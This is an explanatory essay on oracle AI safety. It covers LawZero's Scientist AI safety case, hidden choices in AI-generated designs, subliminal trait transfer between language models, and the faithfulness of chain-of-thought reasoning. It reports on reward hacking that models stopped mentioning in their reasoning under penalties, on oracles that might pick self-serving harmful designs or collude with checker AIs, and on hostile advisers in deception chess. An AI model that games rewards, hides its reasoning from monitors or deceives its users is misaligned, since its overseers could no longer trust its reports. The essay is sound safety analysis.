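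For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either factor. According to the safety case, neither can be computed directly in practice, so it relies on arguments about both.

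The proof is short. Within any band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. This limit is the same in every band, so it also applies to the whole population. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires coordination. Bengio makes the comparison with Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a player needs 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The safety case applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns as safe. If each error has an illustrative 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

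That figure assumes the errors are independent, and the theorem doesn't rely on it. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that learned one false rule, such as treating every calm-sounding message as harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. An appendix to the safety case includes a related concession. Dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of ways predictors can differ grows, but this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

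The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Winning Go strategies are just as rare among random strategies as dangerous predictors are among random predictors, yet training finds them because it rewards winning. The argument therefore depends on nothing in this design rewarding danger in a similar way. That seems right for direct rewards, but indirect ones are harder to rule out.

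Training could indirectly reward planning if planning helps prediction. A network that has to forecast what engineers, generals and other AI systems will do might develop an internal planner, and the planner might acquire an aim of its own. AI researchers call such a component an inner optimizer. It could still predict well during training. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to give false answers to many safety questions, and that training covers such questions and penalizes errors on them. This makes a hidden planner hard to sustain, but one that errs only in circumstances the training questions rarely include could still persist.

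R_shell also seems hard to estimate where it matters most. A randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss, so the bands that contain good predictors are practically empty before training. The safety case suggests using sampling methods from physics to reach them. Testers could also search for dangerous predictors in a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

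Readers who reject the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. If the predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and the posterior's own guarded answers are safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. The drawback is that no real predictor reaches this limit.

### Eliciting what a predictor knows

A predictor may have information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a system learns from thousands of factory inspections, each with sensor readings and an inspector's verdict. When somebody asks whether a new batch is contaminated, the system might estimate whether it is, or it might estimate what an inspector would write. Both methods give the same answer whenever inspectors are right, so training may not determine which one the system learns. The answers differ when the sensors detect something that inspectors miss, which is when people most need the correct one.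 Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) in 2021.

Under the Scientist AI proposal, one instead asks about the contamination itself, in the form reserved for facts. The predictor has learned to use statements of that form to explain what people write. If a batch is contaminated, that one fact can explain the inspector's report, the customers' complaints and the later recall. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to become central to the predictor's model because a short statement of one can explain many observations.

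The weak point is that the words may not keep their meaning. "The batch is contaminated" might come to mean "a careful expert would conclude that the batch is contaminated", which explains much of the same evidence. The literal meaning should explain the data better where the facts leave traces of their own, such as sick customers. It has less of an advantage where experts share a mistake that nothing in the data exposes. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this drift in meaning and suggested checking the predictor's usage against an ordinary language model's.

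Bengio doesn't claim to solve ELK and aims for a more limited guarantee. The predictor's answer counts as "true" if the probability is near 1, "false" if it is near 0, and "unknown" if it is in between. With enough data and computing power, confident answers should become trustworthy, although the predictor may still answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out. That is tolerable for a guardrail, which can block anything marked "unknown", but more of a loss for a scientist who wants the answer.

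No data can prove today that an accident will or won't happen, so a predictor answering questions about future harm needs to assess a statement about probability, such as "the posterior probability of an accident is below 1%." The prior and the data determine whether that statement is true, even if the calculation is very hard, so the predictor can be confident about the statement while remaining uncertain about the accident.

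The guarantee applies to typical questions as computing power grows without limit. A predictor with finite computing power may still be confidently wrong on rare questions, and an AI trying to get past the guardrail would look for those questions. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words. They argue that such beliefs would be dangerous only if they led to a coordinated pattern of false safety estimates, so the argument again depends on the two factors in the bound.

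### Whether prediction stays separate from action

The approach relies on a distinction between predicting and acting, which can look like a matter of labels. A program that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but if someone always plays its highest-rated move, the same program becomes a chess player without any change to its internals.

The best argument that a predictor is not an agent is based on how training selected its outputs. An agent would change its rating of a move in a game to suit what people were likely to do with the rating, but a truthful predictor would give the same rating whether or not anyone intended to play the move. This argument is convincing for questions of fact, but less so when people ask for a plan and carry it out without reading it, because the predictor and user together then pursue a goal. People can also deliberately turn a predictor into an agent by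 connecting it to tools.

A system that forms theories about the whole world will probably form some about itself, including who runs it and what its answers are for. The 2025 proposal tries to limit this by giving the system no memory between questions and keeping any mention of the system out of the questions. When a question has to involve the system, users can ask what would happen if it were disconnected from the world. These precautions would make long-term schemes harder, but a very capable system might still infer a lot about its situation from a single question.

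Scientists learn by running experiments and using instruments, so a system that can't act may fall behind competitors that can. Bengio and colleagues would put searches and tool use into separate code that people can audit, with the predictor checking each step. This may work, but it could need more computing power for the same ability. If bigger networks are more likely to develop internal planners, the added size would undo some of the safety gained from the gentler training.

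### What remains unproved and unbuilt

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible if accuracy means closeness to the posterior, because the same training improves both. Usefulness is another matter, since a more cautious guardrail withholds more answers. The safety case itself is more careful, and leaves the following outside its argument:

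- Harm can come from honest mistakes, when the predictor has too little data or computing power.
- People can misuse an honest predictor.
- Agents built on top of the predictor may be unsafe, and so may several predictors that interact.
- The predictor may have beliefs that it can't express in words.
- The data may not contain enough information for even a perfect posterior to recognize a danger.
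- Attackers may exploit the system with specially designed questions or poisoned data, or somebody may choose the prior and the data in order to produce harmful answers.

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters especially for an oracle that people ask for new designs, because a predictor with no goals could still recommend a material whose worst effect does not appear in its data.

The safety case is theoretical and includes proposed tests but no results. One test would check whether the predictor answers consistently when a question is rephrased or translated. Another would compare its answers about what is true with its answers about what people claim. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with experiments on each component at increasing scales. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products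 in 2027, starting with a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems.

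## What an unexplained answer can hide

An oracle's mistakes matter most when people ask it for a design, because they then build what it describes, including features nobody requested. The finished product can cause harm even if the oracle never escapes its box.

### The choices a request leaves open

A request for a design specifies some properties and leaves the rest open. Someone who asks for a battery with a certain capacity, weight and price hasn't said how thick each seal should be or what the glue should be made of. Many different batteries satisfy the request, so the oracle has to pick one.

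A few open choices are enough to produce an enormous number of acceptable designs. If a design has 60 features that could each go either of two ways without affecting anything in the request, the number of acceptable versions is

2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18.

The oracle's choice therefore carries 60 bits of information that nobody asked for, whereas the operators of a low-bandwidth oracle might hesitate to release even 5 bits at a time.

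Genes are a real example. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, each standing for one amino acid, and nearly every amino acid can be written with at least two different groups. A stretch of 60 amino acids that each have two or more groups can therefore be spelled in at least 2^60 ways, all producing the same protein. The choice of spelling often makes little difference, although it can change how much of the protein a cell makes.

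Some electronic designs have far more possible versions. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a radio component on a 15 by 15 grid in which every square is either metal or empty, which allows 2^225 layouts, or about 5 × 10^67. Most would be useless, but many would still work. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer*, trained a network to design antennas on a 10 by 10 grid. The user specifies how much of the signal the antenna should reflect at each frequency, and the network produces several different layouts that fit. The team built some of them, and measurements confirmed that different layouts gave the requested response. But antennas with the same reflection can differ in gain, in bandwidth and in how well they tolerate small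 manufacturing faults, so an engineer who specified only the reflection would not control the gain.

Most ways of gluing a battery together are equally harmless, so the danger of leaving many choices open depends on how many of the acceptable versions are harmful and on how the oracle picks among them. Suppose one version in a million is harmful, and the builders' tests catch 99% of the harmful ones. Out of 10^18 versions, 10^12 are harmful, and 10^10 of those pass the tests. An oracle that picked at random would deliver one of these about once in 100 million designs. An oracle that selected for harm would have ten billion suitable designs available, although it would still have to find one.

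People could take away some of this choice by setting the open features themselves, for example by tossing a coin for each. They would need to know which features are open and that the design still works after each toss. This is fairly realistic for the spelling of a gene, but much harder for a machine whose parts affect one another, where changing a seal might ruin the battery.

### Three reasons for a harmful design

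In an exchange on LessWrong, readers imagined asking an oracle to design a synthetic microbe that makes healthy bacon. The oracle could supply the genome and a document explaining how the microbe works and how good it is at making bacon. One reader remarked that if the oracle were not friendly, its users might wonder what else the microbe would do once created. The document could be entirely true and still leave out any other effects. The oracle could also list every design it had considered and why it rejected the others, but the reader thought this would be far more than people could ever check.

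The microbe might be harmful because of an honest error by the oracle. Perhaps it makes a compound that damages the liver after ten years, and nothing in the oracle's data shows this. Current design systems make simpler mistakes. According to a report in Wireless Design Online (2025) on AI-designed radio chips from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, the AI can invent elements that don't work, which human designers still have to correct.

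Another possible cause is over-optimization, which means optimizing the stated measure so hard that everything else suffers. If people score designs by how much bacon a vat produces in a day, the best-scoring microbe is probably one that multiplies extremely fast. That microbe might also crowd out other bacteria if someone spilled it into a river. This could happen without the oracle aiming for it or modeling rivers at all. A brief search would probably have found an ordinary microbe that grows fairly well, while a very thorough one finds a microbe that is extreme in every trait that raises the yield.

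The third possibility is that the oracle chose the microbe for its own purposes. Among thousands of microbes with the same yield, it might pick one that will later cause an outbreak, because people would then consult the oracle more and give it more hardware. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes a related danger, in which a more general AI could exploit flaws in specialised programs, such as those for algebra, to give answers that are hard to verify and so carry out plans its user knows nothing about.

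Better data reduces honest errors, and a fuller specification or a less intense search reduces over-optimization. None of these reliably prevents self-serving choices, and a better-informed oracle would find it easier to pick a harmful answer that looked normal. LawZero's predictor is meant to rule out self-serving choices, but its safety case does not cover honest errors.

Tests also work differently in each case. Honest errors have no connection with the test, so if it normally catches 99% of them, about 1% will get through. If the test results are part of the score, over-optimization can find designs that exploit weaknesses in the test. A self-serving oracle that knows the test would consider only designs that pass. People who later discover a harmful feature may be unable to tell which cause was responsible, because the microbe could be identical in all three cases.

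### A circuit that used disconnected parts

An automated process with no goals or understanding can produce a design that puzzles the person who ran it. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit. A program started with 50 random designs, scored them, and filled the next generation mainly with altered copies and mixtures of the better ones. It ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip.

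The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't give it one. A signal passes through each cell in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson also had to recalibrate the score so that circuits that simply connected the input to the output earned nothing. Otherwise, these useless circuits could earn points because of small quirks in the measuring equipment, and he found that evolution would get stuck on them.

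Thompson could see no errors in the final circuit's output. To find out which of its 100 cells mattered, he held cells at a fixed value and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these cells at a fixed value severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

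An engineer working from the wiring diagram would have removed those cells as useless and broken the circuit. The diagram was correct, but it left out the physical effects that the circuit had come to depend on, because engineers normally design chips so that these effects don't matter.

The circuit also depended on conditions that Thompson had not varied when scoring it. It worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady at 43°C and 23.5°C. When he moved the design to another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

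Thompson found the temperature limits by using a 60-watt light bulb and opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He did not need to know how this circuit worked, only that temperature affects chips in general. Simple tests like these can often reveal hidden dependences that come from honest errors or over-optimization, since these often show up under ordinary variations. They are less likely to reveal self-serving choices, because a designer that wanted the circuit to fail later could choose a much less obvious trigger than temperature.

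### Radio chips that engineers can't interpret

Modern design programs also produce puzzling hardware. According to Princeton University (2025), Sengupta's group starts from the required performance and works backwards to counterintuitive layouts that outperform traditional chips. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. In physics, Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors and that nobody understands why it works.

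The main practical difficulty comes when a design fails. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) notes that engineers have no established method for finding the fault in one of these pixelated layouts, which look rather like QR codes. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) describes measuring the electric field of an AI-designed filter to learn how it works.

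AI may also make some of these designs easier to understand. Zhou and Sengupta gave layouts to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each as an ordinary circuit. It identified the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but the frequencies it predicted for their features were about 16% too low, and it misjudged the operating frequency of all five designs intended for 40 GHz. The researchers then gave it seven designs that missed their specifications and let it change up to 12 tiles and see up to five simulations for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. Its description was partly wrong but still good enough for repairs because a simulator checked each attempt.

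None of these reports describes a chip with anything harmful hidden in it. The search programs only optimize a score, and a small piece of patterned metal can do only a limited number of things. A design can be safe even if nobody understands it, but its users then have to establish its safety some other way.

### Intellectual debt

People relied on unexplained answers long before AI. According to the leaflet for modafinil, nobody knows how the drug keeps people awake. Aspirin was discovered in 1897, but scientists could not explain how it works until the late twentieth century. People accumulate what Zittrain (2022) calls "intellectual debt" when they know that something works but not why. They benefit immediately and may find the explanation later, or never.

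Zittrain gives three reasons to worry about this debt. The first is that people who lack a theory of how something works can't easily predict how it will behave in unusual situations. For example, students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways no human would notice, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. The recogniser's good record on ordinary photographs had not indicated that this could happen.

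Unexplained systems also interact. In 2011 a biologist found an unremarkable used book on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27.

At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks. Each rule was reasonable by itself, and neither involved machine learning. As more unexplained answers come into use, the number of possible interactions among them grows very quickly. Twenty drugs can form 190 pairs but more than a million larger combinations. Zittrain observes that people usually discover bad drug interactions only after the drugs are on the market.

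His last worry is that people will stop looking for explanations if answers are good enough without them. Some physicists share this worry. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, and that he considers this unacceptable.

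Zittrain doesn't recommend refusing such answers, and thinks only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He wants society to keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones to investigate first. This seems sensible, and it would make a bad answer easier to trace. But the comparison with drugs mainly covers honest errors. A self-serving oracle might choose a molecule because it would pass a trial and do harm afterwards, which isn't how anyone chose aspirin.

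### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The hidden part of an answer may be a pattern that no reader would notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. The usual experiment works like this:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
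2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same original model and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says "owl".

Almost any list from the teacher was acceptable, and a list of ten numbers with up to three digits each can carry about 100 bits of information. The filter removed every word about owls, but it left the teacher's slight bias toward some digits.

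Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The result depended heavily on the background instructions. When training and test both began with the model's default instructions, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the instructions in both identified the model as ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%, but the same student named a wolf only 13% of the time when the test had no background instructions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans", failed to transfer.

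Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the effect was strongest with the smallest add-ons. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student.

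Other limits on how freely a model fits its training data, such as penalties on large changes, also strengthened the transfer, though developers might have expected them to protect a student from odd influences. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce its numbers. Adding more lists strengthened the transfer too, and with enough of them it appeared even in fully retrained students.

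Removing the pattern from the data is difficult too. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the character that a teacher with a trait overused most, banned it and generated the data again. One teacher, whose trait was a love of slugs, wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and then 8 as the third digit. They found an overused character in 131 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and banning it produced a new one in 102 of those 131. Teachers with neutral instructions never showed this.

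The bans still partly worked. The widest one cut the trait's transfer to students to about a quarter, although much of the difference between the teachers' outputs remained. Overriding a small group of components inside the teacher halved the transfer, while overriding the same number of randomly chosen components had no detectable effect. This requires access to the teacher's internals, which someone with only its answers doesn't have.

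The experiments don't suggest that a list of numbers can change a person's preferences. The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting model, and most of the evidence concerns simple preferences. In a related experiment, a teacher's ordinary written answers did influence different models, but Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges could often find subtle traces of the preference in the text. The risk is therefore greatest when people ask an oracle for data to train another AI, especially a copy of itself. The researchers had told the teacher to love an animal, not to pass the preference on, so an answer can carry hidden content without any intent to hide it.

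An oracle's answer may itself be a trained model. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such a model can contain a planted flaw that no efficient test would find.

### Whether people can check a decisive answer

Yudkowsky takes the difficulty of checking furthest. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for MIRI, he claims that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to be decisive. By decisive he means that acting on it would prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His argument has roughly these steps:

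1. People don't know how to do this now, or they could go and do it without the AI.
2. A plan that works must therefore use facts about the world that the AI knows and people don't.
3. Without those facts, people can't work out everything the plan would cause.
4. They therefore can't confirm that the plan is safe before carrying it out.

He compares this to showing a correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could read every detail and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of. He doesn't think having a second AI check the design would solve the problem either, because if both systems were capable enough, the first could offer the second a share of the gains for approving a harmful design.

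The usual reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To train their antenna network, Yun and colleagues simulated 500,000 random layouts at about 10,000 a day. Simulating every possible layout at that rate would take about 10^26 days, but simulating a single proposed layout takes seconds or minutes. People in the thirteenth century could likewise have tested the air conditioner by building it and feeling whether it blew cold air.

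This shows that a design does what people asked for, but not that it does nothing else, because there is no complete list of its other properties to test. Yudkowsky's third step is about those other properties, so the reply doesn't answer it directly.

Trials partly fill the gap, because they can reveal harm that nobody predicted or understands. If 1 user in 1,000 would suffer a visible injury, the chance that a trial with 3,000 people includes no injuries at all is

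0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

A later stage with 300,000 people would probably reveal injuries a hundred times rarer. If the product is also easy to withdraw, people can stop using it as soon as problems appear. This is how patients came to use modafinil safely without anyone knowing how it works.

Trials are worse at finding harm that appears late, or only on a large scale. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a replacement for the toxic gases then common in refrigerators. The new gases were non-toxic and hard to ignite, and any trial in a kitchen would have confirmed this. Scientists first warned in 1974 that the gases could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. The chemists made an honest mistake, but a self-serving oracle could deliberately propose something whose harm would appear only after the trial ended.

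Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a plan that people must carry out all at once and can't undo. He also claims that an AI whose plans people can fully understand must be much weaker than humans in that field. That seems wrong as a general rule, since mathematicians often understand proofs they could never have found. People could ask an oracle for the unfamiliar facts first and test each one separately before considering a plan that uses them. This would leave less of the plan unexplained, although each test would need to be safe.

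Most of what people want from an oracle is not decisive in Yudkowsky's sense, because it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A cheaper battery or a new antibiotic would still be valuable, and its users could test it in stages. Yudkowsky accepts that safe but weak uses exist, but he objects that they leave a less careful developer free to build something worse. He expects such developers to catch up within about two years. If he is right about the timing, there may be no time for a five-year trial of the decisive answers.

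## Whether explanations help people catch bad answers

An obvious precaution against a harmful design, such as a bacon microbe that spreads disease, is to make the oracle explain its choice. If users could read why the oracle selected this genome over the others, they might find a reason unrelated to bacon.

It is hard to decide how much an explanation should contain. A short summary can leave out the one consideration that matters, and a full record may be too long to read. The important step might be a single line in a record of ten million words, which would take one person 667 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or about four months of full-time work.

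A longer explanation also gives a misaligned oracle more room to influence its reader. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 200-word explanation carries about a thousand bits. Messages of that length shifted political opinions in the persuasion experiments.

Explanations also help with some bad answers more than others. A faithful explanation, one that gives the actual reasons for the answer, would expose an oracle that chose the microbe for its own purposes. It would miss an honest error, because the oracle had no information about the liver damage either, and it would miss over-optimization, because it would truthfully give the highest yield as the reason for choosing the microbe. A reader with information the oracle lacks might still spot these mistakes.

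### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons to compare with this text, so they plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train for more faithful reasoning, describes a careful version of the test:

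1. Find open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the fraction of switches that are acknowledged. Because the questions are open-ended and the hinted answers are wrong, a switch is unlikely to be a lucky guess or a mistake the model would have made anyway.

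Early results were poor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates a model's reasoning from the answer that follows. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

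| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. This is a strong argument for showing people the reasoning as well as the polished explanation. However, the study detected mentions by keyword search, and a model's output can mention a hint without indicating that the hint changed the answer.

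The figures also depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. *Lie to Me* (2026) put overall faithfulness at 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning and at 82.6% when a largely keyword-based procedure did. The two methods disagreed most over hints that appealed to a user's opinion (a gap of 43 percentage points) and hints that appealed to consistency (33 points). In every family of models, hints that applied social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for an oracle whose training rewarded it for pleasing its readers, because that influence on its answers would be among those it was least likely to disclose.

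These tests may be too pessimistic about hard problems. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to design a bridge without working through the loads in text, in which case the text has to contain much of the real reasoning. The tests may also be too optimistic, because the researchers know which hint to look for, while nobody using an oracle would know what reason it had left out. LawZero's proposed explainer is meant to avoid this problem by making the stated reasons part of the calculation that produces the answer.

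### Penalties that fall on the reasoning

Operators can have another AI read a long record for them. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model often wrote out its plan to do this, and a monitor that read the reasoning performed much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

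A developer who finds such plans will be tempted to train them away with a penalty. Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage of Google's safety report that appears in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, the use of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, which might have looked like an improvement.

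But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. At the start, the model gave no hint in its reasoning of 11.2% of its hacks, and by the end this share was 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, and

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

of those were silent. Silent hacks would therefore have become about four times as common. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. OpenAI's researchers had produced the same effect deliberately in 2025.

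Training made the model less likely to mention shortcuts in its reasoning but still rewarded it for taking them, so it more often took shortcuts without mentioning them. This could happen without the model deciding to hide anything. An oracle's developers could cause the same problem by rating its explanations, for instance by giving lower marks to those that worried the raters. The safest rule is to leave the written reasoning out of the score. Developers then have to accept reasoning that is sometimes embarrassing or hard to follow, and customers' ratings could still influence any separate explanation written for them.

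Keeping the reasoning out of the score may not be enough if a model can control what that reasoning says. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its own chain of thought than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Some reasoning may also stop appearing as text, which would leave a monitor unable to read it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential thinking.

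### Taking chess advice from a possible enemy

Even a perfectly readable explanation is useful only if the reader can tell whether it is good. Miller and colleagues have proposed a chess experiment that would measure that ability directly. The player receives advice without knowing whether the adviser is friendly or hostile, but knows the odds, which are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

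A friendly and a hostile oracle would train together with an AI player, using the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The player's opponent would probably train separately, for example by playing against itself, so that it never learned to allow for the oracles. Before each move, the oracle could send one suggestion, several, or suggestions with justifications. Comparing these versions would show how much an explanation helps someone who can't trust its source. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle proposed, which would show whether the advice has any effect.

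One result to look for is the probability of friendliness below which the player ignores the oracle. A threshold of 20% would be more encouraging than one of 40%, because the player would be getting something useful from an oracle that was probably hostile.

Blindly following a probable enemy's advice can also make sense, which would spoil the measurement. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and an oracle with a 15% chance of being friendly names a door. Following it wins 15% of the time, while a random guess wins 10%. A chess player who is about to lose faces a similar choice. Miller and colleagues would therefore track the player's estimated chance of winning and check whether the player takes advice while they still have something to lose.

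If the hostile oracle suggests obvious blunders, the player stops listening, so it has to find moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. This is difficult because it requires knowing how people see a chessboard as well as knowing chess. The oracle could also give excellent advice for a while to gain trust, but the player might then reach a position strong enough to win without help.

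The friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can appreciate, because the best move sometimes looks absurd to a human. It also can't prove its good intentions by talking, because the hostile oracle can say all the same things. An explanation therefore helps only as far as the player can check it against the board.

In 2023, members of LessWrong tried much the same idea with human advisers. In each of the two games in *Deception Chess*, one adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose. All three could discuss every move with the player, who had about three hours.

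| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Roughly 800–900 (US rating) | New to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 (US rating) | About 1900 (Chess.com) |
| Opponent | Program, estimated at 1200–1300 (US rating) | Program, officially 1400 (Chess.com) but probably weaker |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Afterwards | Gave 70% to a liar being the honest adviser | Correctly identified both liars |

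The first result is somewhat encouraging, because the usual rating formula predicts that a player rated 400 points below an opponent will score about 9%. This player tried to judge the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to recognize a good move than to think of one. The same caution led the player to reject a strong pawn move from the honest adviser because it looked like a sacrifice. One liar planned to give good advice and betray the player later, but the opponent collapsed before the liar had a chance. That liar also made up a warning that the player's queen might be trapped, and computer analysis later showed that the warning was correct.

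The second player was sure that one adviser was lying, but followed that adviser's suggestion to take a rook with a knight, and lost the queen. The honest adviser had insisted this was a terrible blunder. The player was running out of time and couldn't work out the consequences. The advisers had found it hard to explain anything beyond one or two moves, so they had to argue from general principles, which a liar can do as convincingly as an honest adviser.

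The first player won despite misjudging the advisers, while the second judged them correctly and lost. Two games with different players and opponents can't establish much, and neither included a version with unexplained moves for comparison. But they suggest that being able to evaluate the position protected the first player, and that discussion was a poor substitute for the second, who couldn't evaluate it.

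In a similar exercise, one person wrote the arguments of an honest and a dishonest AI about a chess position and invited readers to choose between them. One reader, who estimated his Chess.com rating at about 1450, questioned both at length and became 75% confident in the liar. He had been much less confident in an earlier puzzle, where he could only read a fixed debate. The liar's move turned an advantage worth about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size, and the reader found it hard to see why even with a computer's analysis. Another reader of about the same strength spent less time on the puzzles and picked the honest side in both, mainly because the other side's suggestions seemed too drastic.

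### More accurate or more trusting

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with law-school admission test questions and with judging whether reviews were positive. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Its advice made their answers more accurate, but adding explanations did not increase accuracy further. People who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong.

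The length of an explanation seems to have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not improve accuracy.

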